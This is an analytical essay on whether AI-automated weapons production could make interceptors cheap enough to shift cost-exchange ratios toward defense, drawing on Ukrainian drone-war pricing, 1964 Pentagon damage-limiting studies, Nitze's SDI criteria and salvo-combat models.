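# Can automated mass production tip cost-exchange ratios toward defense?

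## The question and the argument for a shift toward defense

A cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker spends to add one more weapon to an attack with what a defender spends to stop that weapon. Military planners use it to judge whether a defense can keep pace with an opponent who keeps building weapons. For ballistic missiles, the ratio has usually favored the attacker, which is one reason no country has a defense that could stop a large nuclear strike. Some analysts now expect AI to change this by doing much of the work of designing and producing weapons, so that interceptors (the weapons that destroy incoming missiles and drones) become cheap and plentiful. It is unclear whether that would tip the ratio toward defense, and the answer may differ for ballistic missiles, drones and software.

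In current wars, a defender can spend anywhere from less than a tenth to more than a hundred times the price of a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, to shoot at it. *Lockheed Martin announces cheaper Patriot interceptor missile* (Sampson, 2026) puts the Shahed at about $35,000 and the PAC-3, an interceptor fired by the American Patriot air-defense system, at about $4 million. A recent order was priced similarly. In November 2026 the United States approved the sale of 500 PAC-3s to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each, according to *Why Ukraine’s new Patriot deal won’t solve its biggest air defense problem?* (Mukhina, 2026). Interceptor drones, which are small, cheap drones built to hit other drones, cost far less. Hanna Hvozdiar, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, gave their average price as up to $3,000, according to *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds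 in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

### What the ratio measures

The cost-exchange ratio is the attacker's cost of adding one weapon divided by the defender's cost of offsetting it, so a ratio above 1 favors defense. Both are marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more unit, not an average that includes development and fixed equipment. Many writers invert the ratio. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026), for example, puts the exchange at about 85 to 1 against Ukraine when a Patriot missile is used against a Shahed, or roughly 0.012 by this definition. In the 1980s the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze used this comparison as a test of whether to build missile defenses at all, a use that Costlow (2022) disputes in *A Curious Criterion*.

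News reports usually compare the price of one interceptor with the price of one drone, which leaves out misses. An interceptor's kill probability is the chance that it destroys its target. Air Force Times gives an average success rate of over 60% for Ukrainian interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000. At 60%, a crew that keeps launching until one hits will use about 1.7 on average (1 divided by 0.6), so each kill costs about $5,000 to $8,300. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* quotes a higher figure from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in March 2026, about $10,000 per Shahed. At that figure, a $35,000 Shahed costs 3.5 times as much as shooting it down, whereas comparing prices per shot would give a ratio of 7 to 12.

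Fewer than one Shahed in ten hits its target, so Russia pays around $350,000 per target struck, according to *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Russian planners need that figure to decide whether the campaign is worth its price. The cost-exchange ratio should instead use the $35,000 that each additional drone costs Russia, because the defender has to respond to every drone, whether or not it would have got through.

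Offsetting a weapon can also cost more than destroying it. A Ukrainian National Guard commander who goes by Phoenix told Air Force Times that his interceptor crews need better radar. If a bigger attack forces the defender to pay for more radars, launchers and crews, those costs count in the denominator along with the interceptors. The ratio also describes a particular pairing of weapons, not a whole war. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save* that downing one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones costs anywhere from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on what the defender fires.

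The offense-defense balance is broader than any of these. It describes whether attacking or defending is easier once geography, budgets and the stakes are taken into account. A defense can be well worth having even when its cost-exchange ratio is bad. Wes Rumbaugh argued this in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, using the example of the American destroyers that were shooting down Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. One of them, the USS Gravely, stopped a cruise missile with gun rounds that probably cost less than the missile did, but only after the missile had come within a mile of a $2 billion ship and its crew. Peter Mitchell, an American air defense officer, argues in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents.

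Both are right about the decision to fire. An officer who has an interceptor ready when a missile is inbound has no reason to think about ratios. The ratio matters over months and years, when the attacker can keep adding weapons and the defender must keep buying interceptors. Rumbaugh grants that the United States cannot afford to "play catch" with every Houthi missile indefinitely. A ratio of 1 is the break-even point only when both sides have equal money to spend. Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's, so if each spent the same share of its output and no ally helped, Ukraine would need a ratio of about 10 to offset everything Russia could buy.

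### Missiles, drones and automated factories

A ballistic missile flies under power only during the boost phase, when its engines lift it toward space. In midcourse the warhead coasts above the atmosphere, and in the terminal phase it re-enters and falls on its target. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, use the same three phases to classify interception. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a land-based missile travelling between Russia or China and the United States takes less than 30 minutes and moves at about 20 times the speed of sound. The American system for stopping such missiles works in midcourse. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, sensors detect the launch, a fire-control system sends up one or more three-stage rockets, and each releases a "kill vehicle" that uses its own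 sensors to find the warhead and ram it. Patriot does a similar job at shorter range and later in the flight. Its radar tracks the incoming weapon, the system calculates a collision point, and the PAC-3 interceptor flies there and destroys the target by hitting it. Interceptors need speed and guidance that an attacking missile can do without, and Rumbaugh found that American defensive missiles cost, overall, about twice as much as offensive ones in the 2024 budget.

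A one-way attack drone is a much simpler machine. OSMP's *Do not approach munitions* classes the Shahed as essentially a guided missile, because it flies to a preselected target and explodes there. The version Russia first used, which it calls the Geran-2, had a fiberglass body 11.5 feet long, a 50-horsepower piston engine and a 118-pound warhead, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. A satellite receiver and motion sensors kept it on a preprogrammed route. Russian engineers have since added live video, radio links that let an operator steer the drone in flight, and jet engines that take some models to about 300 miles per hour, twice the top speed of the original. Interceptor drones chase these weapons and ram them or explode nearby. As of early 2026, human pilots did most of the steering.

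"Automated mass production" covers two kinds of work. AI systems would do the design, test analysis and paperwork, and robots would do the assembly. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has set out the argument most fully. His argument needs only the AI systems, and he treats better robots as a bonus. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he lists the tasks AI would do: writing software, laying out circuits, drawing parts, doing research in physics and chemistry, and managing projects. People would still run the experiments. He notes that faster thinking eventually stops helping, because the program can go no faster than its tests.

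### Pimpale's argument

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) applies this to nuclear weapons. A country that strikes first must expect some of its enemy's missiles to survive and be fired back, and the paper attributes part of the stability of the past decades to the expense of stopping them. Suppose an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Every dollar spent on offense then forces ten on defense, so the ratio is 0.1 and missile defense is a losing strategy. Now suppose one country has a large lead in AI and uses it to automate most of the design, integration and production labor in its weapons programs. Its costs fall while its rival's stay the same. If its interceptors fall to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio is 10, and it makes sense to build interceptors in bulk.

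The figures are illustrative, not estimates. The "defender" in this ratio is whoever fires the interceptors, which in Pimpale's scenario is the country that struck first. In that scenario, its missile defense only has to intercept the warheads that survive the first strike, perhaps a few dozen. Pimpale considers a defense against an intact arsenal implausible.

Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 80,000 Hours that missile defense favors the attacker and will probably continue to. Decoys, which imitate real weapons so that the defense wastes interceptors on them, often cost much less than the interceptors. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also think rivals would respond during the years it takes to build a new defense.

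### Five premises

The cost-exchange ratio is A / (n × D), where A is the attacker's cost of one more weapon, n is the number of interceptors needed per weapon, and D is the defender's cost per interceptor, including its share of radars and launchers. The formula helps to show where the two sides disagree. The first two rows of the table are Pimpale's cases, and each of the other rows changes one number in the second row.

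| Case | Missile (A) | Interceptor (D) | Interceptors per missile (n) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $1 million | $10 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| Interceptor 100 times cheaper | $1 million | $100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Interceptor only 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Missile 100 times cheaper as well | $10,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ten interceptors per missile | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 | 1 |

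The argument for a shift toward defense depends on five premises, which apply with small changes to drones and to software. (In software the attacker pays to find and exploit a flaw in a program, and the defender pays to find and repair it.)

1. Automation makes interceptors much cheaper and much more numerous. Pimpale's illustration takes a hundredfold fall in price, although he expects roughly a tenfold fall per interceptor, which would bring his example only to break-even. Numbers matter as much as price. The US Army's budget for 2026 paid for 357 of the newest PAC-3s, and its request for 2027 is for 2,798, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army reveals major missile air defense build-up in FY2027 budget*. Ukraine's 500 do not exist yet and should arrive a couple of years into the 2030s, as Stone, Shalal and Balmforth (2026), in *US approves $2.1 billion Patriot missile sale to Ukraine*,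 reported.

2. Automation helps the attacker less. Missiles and drones come out of factories too, and if both sides' costs fall by the same factor the ratio stays where it was. Pimpale secures this premise by assumption: the rival lacks the AI.

3. The number of interceptors needed per attacking weapon stays small as attacks grow. Interceptors miss, so a defender who cannot accept a leaker (a weapon that gets past the defense) will fire several at each target. In a salvo, where many weapons arrive so close together that the defense must meet them all at once, there may be no time to see what the first shot did before firing the second.

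4. The attacker cannot restore the ratio cheaply. Besides decoys, it can put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. Take a decoy that costs $10,000 and draws one of Pimpale's $100,000 interceptors: for that addition to the attack the ratio is back at 0.1, however good it looks for the missile itself. Foam-and-plywood decoys already make up about a third of Russia's mass drone attacks, Air Force Times reported.

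5. The defender's lead lasts long enough to matter. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a disarming capability, and a rival who sees this coming can enlarge its arsenal, sabotage the leader's AI or ask for a treaty. With drones the clock runs faster. CSIS found that Russia changes the Geran in response to Ukrainian defenses on a cycle of weeks.

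How strong each premise must be depends on the starting ratio. In Pimpale's example the ratio starts at 0.1, so interceptor costs must fall by more than ten times the factor by which missile costs fall before defense has the cost advantage. By Zelenskyy's figures, the ratio for interceptor drones against the Shahed is already 3.5, so cheaper production matters less there than whether the ratio holds against larger attacks and faster drones.

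## Nitze's cost test for missile defense and its critics

The cost-exchange ratio entered American nuclear policy in 1964 through a Pentagon study of "damage limiting", which meant limiting deaths and damage to industry if the Soviet Union attacked. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, assigned the study to Glenn Kent, an Air Force general. Kent (2008) recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he wanted a single analysis of every way to reduce the damage, so that the Pentagon could see where the next dollar would reduce it most.

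### The 1964 study

The first version, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (January 1964), looks ahead to 1970 and compares four ways to spend money: civil defense such as fallout shelters, interceptors against missiles, interceptors against bombers, and American missiles that would destroy Soviet ones before launch. Shelters were the best first purchase. Against 400 missiles, about 30% of Americans would survive with no new spending, and 52% with $5.8 billion of fallout shelters. Shelters don't protect factories, though, and further protection was much more expensive.

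The analysts found the marginal cost of defense by choosing a share of American industry that should survive, enlarging the Soviet attack, and working out what the United States would have to spend to restore that share. They priced a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. Offsetting one more missile cost $80 million if half of industry was to survive, $140 million for 60%, $260 million for 70% and $500 million for 80%. The cost-exchange ratio, Soviet cost divided by American cost, therefore fell from 0.31 to 0.05 as the level of protection rose.

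The interceptors were cheap. The analysts estimated that one for Nike-X, the American missile defense then in development, would cost $1.25 million and have an 80% kill probability, so a comparison of unit prices would have given a ratio of 20. Much of the extra cost came from the attacker's freedom to choose targets. The analysts assumed that Soviet planners would know where the defenses were and would hit undefended cities first, as long as those offered more damage per missile. To save more industry, the United States had to protect less valuable cities too, and each protected area needed a radar and related installations costing $400 million. A missile fired at a defended city would also release about ten objects for the interceptors to deal with.

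Destroying Soviet missiles on the ground looked like a better buy. But this could not destroy missiles on submarines or in unknown locations, so the United States had to pay separately to offset those. Beyond that expense, with three missiles at each Soviet launch site, the ratio for further Soviet spending was about 1.1 when 50% to 70% of industry was to survive. If the Soviets instead put one missile at each site, the ratio fell to 0.56 at 50% survival and 0.33 at 70%.

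The Pentagon's leaders then asked the armed services for fuller studies. In September, Kent's team combined these in the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964). This version added antisubmarine warfare and long-range fighter defenses, and it measured survival mainly by how many people survived. The table gives the results as cost-exchange ratios.

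| Share surviving | January 1964 (industry, defenses only) | September 1964 (population, all measures) | Kent's later figures (population) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 60% | 0.18 | 1.7 to 2.5 | – |
| 70% | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.83 | – |
| 85% | – | 0.71 | – |
| 90% | – | 0.59 | 0.17 |

The September figures divide total Soviet spending by total American spending, so cheap early measures such as shelters raise the ratios. The marginal ratios are still near break-even. When the Soviets spent another $16 billion to double their forces, the United States had to spend another $14.7 billion to keep 70% of its people alive or $19.1 billion to keep 85% alive, ratios of about 1.1 and 0.84.

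These results also depend on who fires first. In the September study's main case, the United States first strikes Soviet missile sites, submarine ports and bomber bases, so its defenses face only the remaining weapons, including about 22% of the land-based missiles. Pimpale's scenario also has the United States strike first. If the Soviets fired everything at American cities first, the surviving share would be about 14 percentage points lower for the same money.

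Kent later judged the published September ratios too favorable because, he writes, they relied on Soviet costs converted at the official ruble-dollar exchange rate. By his account, the ratio at American prices was about 0.5 for 70% survival and probably 0.17 for 90%. His explanation seems to conflict with the study's text, which describes Soviet costs as the prices that American manufacturers would have charged. Still, Kent says he showed Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara the less favorable figures. McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race and should avoid it. He also expected opponents to point out that 70% survival meant some 60 million dead. He preferred to negotiate limits on nationwide defenses, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in the ABM Treaty of 1972.

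### Nitze's criteria and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Some economists expected technology to change the cost-exchange ratio. McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, predicted that effective missile defenses might become affordable in the 1970s. In a comment on the paper, the University of Chicago economist Harold Demsetz pointed out that another contributor to the volume had assumed the opposite and that neither had given evidence.

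The argument returned in the 1980s with far more money at stake. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, researched defenses against ballistic missiles, including weapons in orbit. In February 1985 Nitze set three conditions for any resulting defense. It had to work, survive an attack, and be "cost effective at the margin". In a passage Costlow quotes, Nitze explained that extra defenses must be cheap enough that the other side would have "no incentive to add additional offensive capability to overcome the defense". Otherwise he expected the Soviets to respond with more missiles and countermeasures.

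In 1986 Nitze restated the condition in terms of cost, saying that a defense must cost less to keep effective than the attacker would pay for the countermeasures and extra missiles needed to beat it. This amounts to requiring a cost-exchange ratio above 1. He wrote in his memoir that he did not believe American technology could meet the condition at the time, but he thought a breakthrough was possible and could give the United States leverage in arms talks. His critics suspected that he wanted to trade SDI away for Soviet concessions.

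Estimates of the ratio differed by a factor of at least 50. One Soviet source told the Washington Post that a highly efficient countermeasure system would cost 1% to 2% as much as the defense, a ratio of 0.01 to 0.02. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) made the conservative case for a ratio above 1, citing the falling costs of computing and space launches. A logic gate, the basic unit of a computer, cost about $10 in the late 1950s and $0.00002 by 1985. A $3,000 personal computer could do roughly what a mainframe costing the equivalent of $15 million had done in the mid-1960s, a 5,000-fold fall in price.

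Heritage's reason for thinking that the defender would gain more from this was that missiles had already used up most of the benefit. The average miss distance had shrunk from about five miles in the early 1960s to under 100 meters for the newest American missile, so better electronics could add little. A defense needed computing for much harder work, such as telling warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors to targets, and every pound saved made it cheaper to put in orbit. Heritage even listed artificial intelligence among the remedies for labor-intensive programming, which was becoming the bottleneck. (This is close to the second premise of the current argument about AI, that automation helps the attacker less.)

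Heritage also argued that Soviet countermeasures would be slow and expensive. To escape weapons that attack in the boost phase, the Soviets could build missiles whose engines burn for one or two minutes instead of three to five. But such missiles need more fuel and carry fewer warheads, and Heritage expected the Soviets to take at least ten years to field them after learning which defense the United States had chosen. Heritage estimated that a first American system, which would attack missiles in the boost phase and protect missile silos, would cost $60 billion to $100 billion.

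Heritage did not give the cost of stopping one more missile. When one component becomes nearly free, the total cost falls only by that component's share. If computing made up a fifth of the cost of a defense, a 5,000-fold fall in computing prices would cut the total by about 20%.

In *Science* in 1986, the astrophysicists George Field and David Spergel estimated both sides of the cost comparison for infrared lasers in orbit. Each laser can destroy only so many missiles before their engines burn out, so the Soviets could respond by building more missiles and launching them together from a small area. Even with low estimates for the cost of the defense and high estimates for the cost of the extra missiles, Field and Spergel found that stopping a missile was substantially more expensive than adding one, so the ratio was below 1. Their result applies to one kind of weapon and one kind of launch,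 and leaves open other designs such as Brilliant Pebbles, the small orbiting interceptors that came later in the program. But unlike Heritage's price trends, it addresses the ratio that Nitze's condition depends on.

### Costlow's objections

Costlow, who worked on missile defense policy at the Pentagon, accepts that stopping a missile probably still costs more than building one, but he denies that this should settle whether to build a defense. He argues that Nitze's condition rests on four assumptions about the adversary: that it knows the true cost-exchange ratio, that it wants to spend what it would take to beat the defense, that it can afford to, and that it does not already believe it can get through.

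The assumption that an adversary knows the ratio matters less than it seems to. An adversary that does not know it has to guess, and McGuire argued that military planners guess pessimistically. Each side tends to underestimate the damage it can inflict and overestimate the damage it would suffer, which pushes both toward offensive weapons. Uncertainty could therefore lead to more missiles than accurate knowledge would.

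Money is a better objection. Costlow asks whether anyone would call a defense worthless if it stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities but its interceptors cost more than the warheads. Surely no one would, and North Korea could not outspend the United States anyway. Russia and China, however, have far more to spend than North Korea. As for confidence, Costlow points out that senior Russian officials already say they can defeat American defenses, so they may see no need to respond to new ones. That confidence presumably rests on the weapons Russia has now, and a much larger American defense might weaken it.

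Costlow also asks why critics apply the test only to missile defense. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion to procure, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less, yet the United States keeps buying carriers. The comparison is only partly fair, because an enemy has to sink a carrier to stop it doing its many jobs but can offset an interceptor by adding one more missile. Costlow would reply that a defense also deters attacks, and that nobody can calculate what those attacks would have cost.

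More broadly, Costlow argues that the objective should come before the measure of cost. He borrows an example from the RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean. Allied planners in the Second World War looked for the cheapest way to sink enemy ships, but they needed to stop the ships from doing their job, which mines might have done for less. Costlow applies this to a defense that could stop 200 missiles but would cost more than the missiles did. He thinks it would be well worth having, partly because an attacker would hesitate to send more than 200 for fear that the United States would take the attack for a first strike. The argument holds up except for the point about misreading, which adds little because 200 missiles would already look like a first strike.

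### Damage averted and relative budgets

Uzi Rubin, who ran Israel's missile-defense organization in the 1990s, judges an interceptor as Peter Mitchell does, by the damage it prevents. Suppose a $35,000 drone has a 50% chance of reaching a power transformer if nobody shoots at it, and losing the transformer would cost $12.5 million. The expected damage is $6.25 million. An interceptor with an 80% kill probability prevents $5 million of that. If the interceptor costs $4 million, the cost-exchange ratio is about 0.009, but firing still leaves the defender $1 million better off on average.

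An interceptor's purchase price can understate the cost of firing it. If the same interceptor might be needed next week to prevent $30 million of damage from a ballistic missile, firing it at the drone risks $30 million to save $5 million. A crew with a cheap interceptor drone available should try that first.

If this exchange happens 5,000 times in a year, the attacker spends $175 million. The defender spends $20 billion on interceptors and averts $25 billion of damage, for a net benefit of $5 billion. But averting damage doesn't provide money for interceptors, which still have to be funded from someone's budget and manufactured. If the defender can buy 2,500 a year, about seven times the number of new PAC-3s in the US Army's 2026 budget, and starts with 1,000 in stock, its stock shrinks at a rate of 2,500 a year and runs out in less than five months. After that, no interceptor is available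 for half the drones.

Even a defender that never ran out of interceptors would gain less than the first example suggests. Each drone would cost it $5.25 million, made up of $4 million for the interceptor and $1.25 million in expected damage, since one shot in five misses. Without interceptors, each drone would cost it $6.25 million. Interception therefore cuts the loss per drone by 16%, and the attacker still spends only $35,000 to impose the remaining $5.25 million. So each shot can be worth firing even when the campaign as a whole costs the defender far more than the attacker.

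A simple inequality shows how long the defender can keep up. Call the attacker's yearly budget B_A and the cost of one more weapon A, so that the attacker can add B_A / A weapons a year. If offsetting each weapon costs the defender C, the defender needs C × B_A / A a year to offset them all. Its own budget, B_D, has to be at least that large. Since A / C is the cost-exchange ratio, R, the condition is:

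B_D / B_A ≥ 1 / R

A defender can therefore sustain an unfavorable ratio only while its budget exceeds the attacker's by at least the same factor. At a ratio of 0.5 it needs twice the attacker's money, and at 0.1 it needs ten times as much. In the drone example it needs about 114 times as much, so countering $175 million of drones takes $20 billion of interceptors.

The budgets in this inequality are what each side will spend on the contest, so Costlow's doubts about the adversary's willingness to spend are doubts about the size of its budget. A rich country that spends little on missiles can be as easy to keep up with as a poor one that spends all it can. The inequality also describes a steady rate of spending, so a defender with a large stockpile can spend less than it requires for a while. It assumes that the defender tries to offset every weapon, so a defender that lets through some drones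 whose targets are worth less than an interceptor can also spend less.

By the January 1964 study's estimates, a country willing to spend about three times what the Soviets spent on extra missiles could have held the surviving share of its industry at 50%, and one willing to spend 20 times as much could have held it at 80%. A wealthier country could therefore defend itself despite a bad ratio, but the ratio limited how much protection its advantage in wealth could buy.

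How much automation must cut interceptor costs also depends on the two sides' budgets. At Pimpale's starting ratio of 0.1, and with missile costs unchanged, a defender with five times the attacker's budget must halve the cost of each interceptor to keep pace. A defender with a fifth of the attacker's budget must cut it to one-fiftieth.

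## How many interceptors each attacking weapon requires

The cost of offsetting one more weapon, which the budget arithmetic takes as given, is roughly the price of an interceptor times the number needed per weapon (n in the formula for the cost-exchange ratio). Premise 3 of the argument for a shift toward defense is that n stays small as attacks grow. Whether it does depends on how often interceptors hit, how many weapons arrive together and how many the defender can tolerate getting through.

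### Repeated shots

If a defender fires n interceptors at one weapon, each with an independent kill probability P, the weapon gets through only when all n miss, which happens with probability (1 − P)^n. At P = 0.7, the weapon has a 30% chance of getting through against one interceptor, 9% against two, 2.7% against three and 0.8% against four. Each additional interceptor costs as much as the last but reduces that chance by less.

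For a salvo, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a formula from Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress's textbook *Combat Modeling*:

Expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking weapons and D is the number of interceptors, although the same letters stood for prices in the cost-exchange formula. Q is the chance that a weapon hits its target if no interceptor destroys it. The defender fires all the interceptors in one round, spread evenly among the weapons, so D/A is the number fired at each weapon.

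If P = 0.7 and Q = 1, so that every leaker hits, a defender who fires 200 interceptors at 100 attackers lets 100 × 0.3² = 9 through. If both sides double, each attacker still faces two shots, and 18 get through. To keep the number at 9 against 200 attackers, the defender needs about 540 interceptors. The second hundred attackers require about 340 more interceptors, or 3.4 each. This is more than the average of 2.7 per attacker because the defender must also fire more at the original hundred, to cut every attacker's chance of getting through from 9% to 4.5%.

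The formula is exact only when D/A is a whole number, because a defender can't fire a fraction of an interceptor. Otherwise, D = kA + r, where every attacker receives k interceptors and r attackers receive one extra. The expected number of leakers is then (A − r)(1 − P)^k + r(1 − P)^(k+1). With 543 interceptors, 57 attackers face two shots and 143 face three, so the expected number of leakers is just under 9.

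Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that this even spread leaves the fewest leakers on average, but it requires coordination. If launch crews pick targets at random, some attackers draw four or five interceptors and others draw none, and the expected number of leakers is A(1 − P/A)^D. In the example of 100 attackers and 200 interceptors, that is 24.5 leakers instead of 9. An uncoordinated defender would need about 340 interceptors to match the coordinated one, so good targeting software can save as much as a large cut in interceptor price. When attackers outnumber interceptors, even perfect coordination leaves some attackers with no interceptor assigned to them. Eighty interceptors against 100 attackers destroy 56 and let 44 through, and each additional attacker is certain to get through.

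### Saturation

The Washburn–Kress formula lets the defender launch every interceptor it owns. A real ship or battery can launch and guide only so many in the minutes before a salvo arrives. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, built such a limit into a model of two fleets firing missiles at each other. One salvo from fleet A puts this many of fleet B's ships out of action:

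ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

A and B are now numbers of ships. Each A ship fires α accurate missiles, each B ship can destroy b₃ incoming missiles, and b₁ hits put a B ship out of action. Swapping the roles gives fleet A's losses, ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁. The defense stops every missile up to its capacity and none beyond it.

Suppose five attacking ships fire eight accurate missiles each, and three defending ships can each shoot down 12. The defenders shoot down 36 of the 40 missiles, and four hit. If two hits disable a ship, the defender loses two of its three ships. With only four attacking ships, the defenders would shoot down all 32 missiles and lose nothing. A sixth attacking ship would enlarge the salvo by 20%, to 48 missiles, but triple the hits to 12, twice as many as it takes to disable all three defending ships.

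To offset the sixth ship, the defender has to destroy eight more missiles in the same few minutes. More interceptors in the magazine don't help with this. The defender may need more launchers and radars, or another ship.

In practice the threshold is less sharp. *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model* (Armstrong, 2011) simulates battles in which each missile and each interception succeeds or fails at random. In one scenario an attacker fires six missiles, the defender tries to stop three, and every attempt on either side has a 67% chance of success. Over 50,000 simulated battles the defender lost 0.68 ships on average, close to the result from Hughes's equation. But it lost nothing in 14% of the battles and about 1.5 ships or more in 5%. A defense with some spare capacity can therefore still let missiles through, and an overloaded one sometimes avoids losses by chance.

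Hughes checked the idea against the Pacific War. In the four big carrier battles of 1942, one carrier's aircraft put roughly one enemy carrier out of action, and he could fit the results without a separate term for defense. By the Battle of the Marianas in June 1944, American fighters and gunners were stopping so many Japanese aircraft that he had to subtract them explicitly. Fitting past battles is easier than predicting new ones. Hughes describes a thesis in which T. R. Beall reproduced historical battles with simple equations, but only after putting in the hit probabilities observed in those battles, many of them unexpectedly low. The Center for Maritime Strategy, a naval think tank, notes that the values analysts use for ships' defenses have had little scrutiny since 1994.

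### Fights in which the shooters survive

Many discussions of drone warfare use a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets it out for a Red and a Green army. When both sides aim their fire, the equations are R′ = −gG and G′ = −rR. R and G are the numbers still fighting, R′ and G′ are the rates at which those numbers change, and r and g measure the fighting ability of one Red or Green unit. Dividing one equation by the other shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. An army's fighting strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers. If 100 Red units fight 70 equally good Green ones to the end, about 71 Red units survive, since 100² − 70² is 5,100 and its square root is about 71.

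When both sides fire blindly into an area, the equations become R′ = −gRG and G′ = −rRG. A larger force now also offers more targets. The quantity rR − gG stays constant, and only 30 Red units survive. This is the linear law, while the square law describes aimed fire. Hughes adds that the square law fits records of ground battles poorly, partly because it ignores terrain and prepared positions.

The squared advantage arises because surviving units keep firing. A larger force loses fewer units early, so its lead in firepower grows. Single-use interceptors don't get this benefit, because each is used up whether it hits or misses, and the missile it chases is not shooting at the interceptors still in their launchers. In Hughes's comparison of three aircraft carriers against two, the side with three loses the equivalent of 0.76 of a carrier under continuous fire. If both sides launch their aircraft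 in a single strike, it loses two, because the weaker side delivers its whole attack before anything can stop it.

Lanchester's equations suit fighter aircraft or armed drones that shoot at each other and fly on to the next target. Even then, the number of defenders needed depends heavily on the model. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) puts the number of drones needed to defend against 50 attackers at 21, 52 or 65, depending on how the simulation treats losses. The figure of 21 came from a version in which destroyed defenders kept steering the attackers away. A ground-based gun is also reusable, but drones usually fly past it toward other targets. The gun is limited by how many drones it can hit while they are in range, which is closer to Hughes's capacity than to Lanchester's attrition.

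### Firing again only after a miss

A defender with enough time can fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire again only if it missed, a tactic called shoot-look-shoot. *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) gives the expected number of shots as 1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + …, where q₁ is the chance that the first shot misses and q₂ the chance that the second does. With a kill probability of P = 0.7 per shot and at most two shots, the defender uses an average of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 interceptors per weapon. Firing two at once always uses two and gives the same 91% chance of a kill.

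The saving in interceptors is larger for the second hundred attacking weapons. Against 200 weapons, a first round of 200 interceptors leaves 60 on average, and another 103 interceptors reduce the number that get through to 9. The total is 303 instead of 543. The second hundred weapons require about 1.7 interceptors each instead of 3.4.

Waiting to see whether one interceptor hits before firing another only works if the sensors can tell a hit from a miss. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and crews get two attempts, mistaking one miss in five for a hit raises the chance that a drone gets through from 9% to about 13%. Waiting also takes time, and fast drones leave less of it. If crews can chase drones across a 50-mile belt and need five minutes per attempt, they get four attempts at a drone flying at 150 miles per hour, and fewer than 1% get through. At 300 miles per hour they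 get two attempts, and 9% get through.

Ballistic missiles leave so little time that a defender who waits to see whether the first shots hit before firing again can need more interceptors in total. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, estimated that a defense of the continental United States could fire all its interceptors at once from a single site, but would need four to nine sites to shoot, look and shoot again. An attacker can aim its whole salvo at the area that one site defends, so each site needs a full set of interceptors. At 130 interceptors per site, four sites hold 520, while a defender that fires two at once needs 200 at one site.

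### Launchers, radars and undefended targets

Wilkening treats four shots per target as a reasonable upper limit when they are all fired together. The radar must track and communicate with every interceptor in flight, and its performance may degrade when there are too many. An interceptor closing on the target may also mistake the one ahead of it for the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that interceptors could destroy each other and that a ship can store and launch only a limited number of missiles.

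If the defender in the earlier example owns 543 interceptors but can launch and guide only 300 while the 200 attackers are within reach, half the attackers face two shots and half face one. Then 39 attackers get through, and 243 interceptors go unused. A factory that makes interceptors cheaper does not fix this unless it also makes launchers and radars cheaper. The limit is tighter for interceptors in orbit because only a few of them are in position to reach a given launch site at any moment, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026).

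A defender can reduce n by ignoring weapons headed for places it doesn't need to protect. If 100 of 200 attacking weapons are flying toward power transformers and the rest toward empty fields, firing 200 interceptors at the first group leaves 9 hits on transformers and uses one interceptor per attacking weapon. But the defender must know where each weapon will land, which is harder to predict for a drone that an operator can steer than for a warhead on a fixed path. The attacker can also adapt. The 1964 planners assumed that Soviet missiles would strike undefended cities first.

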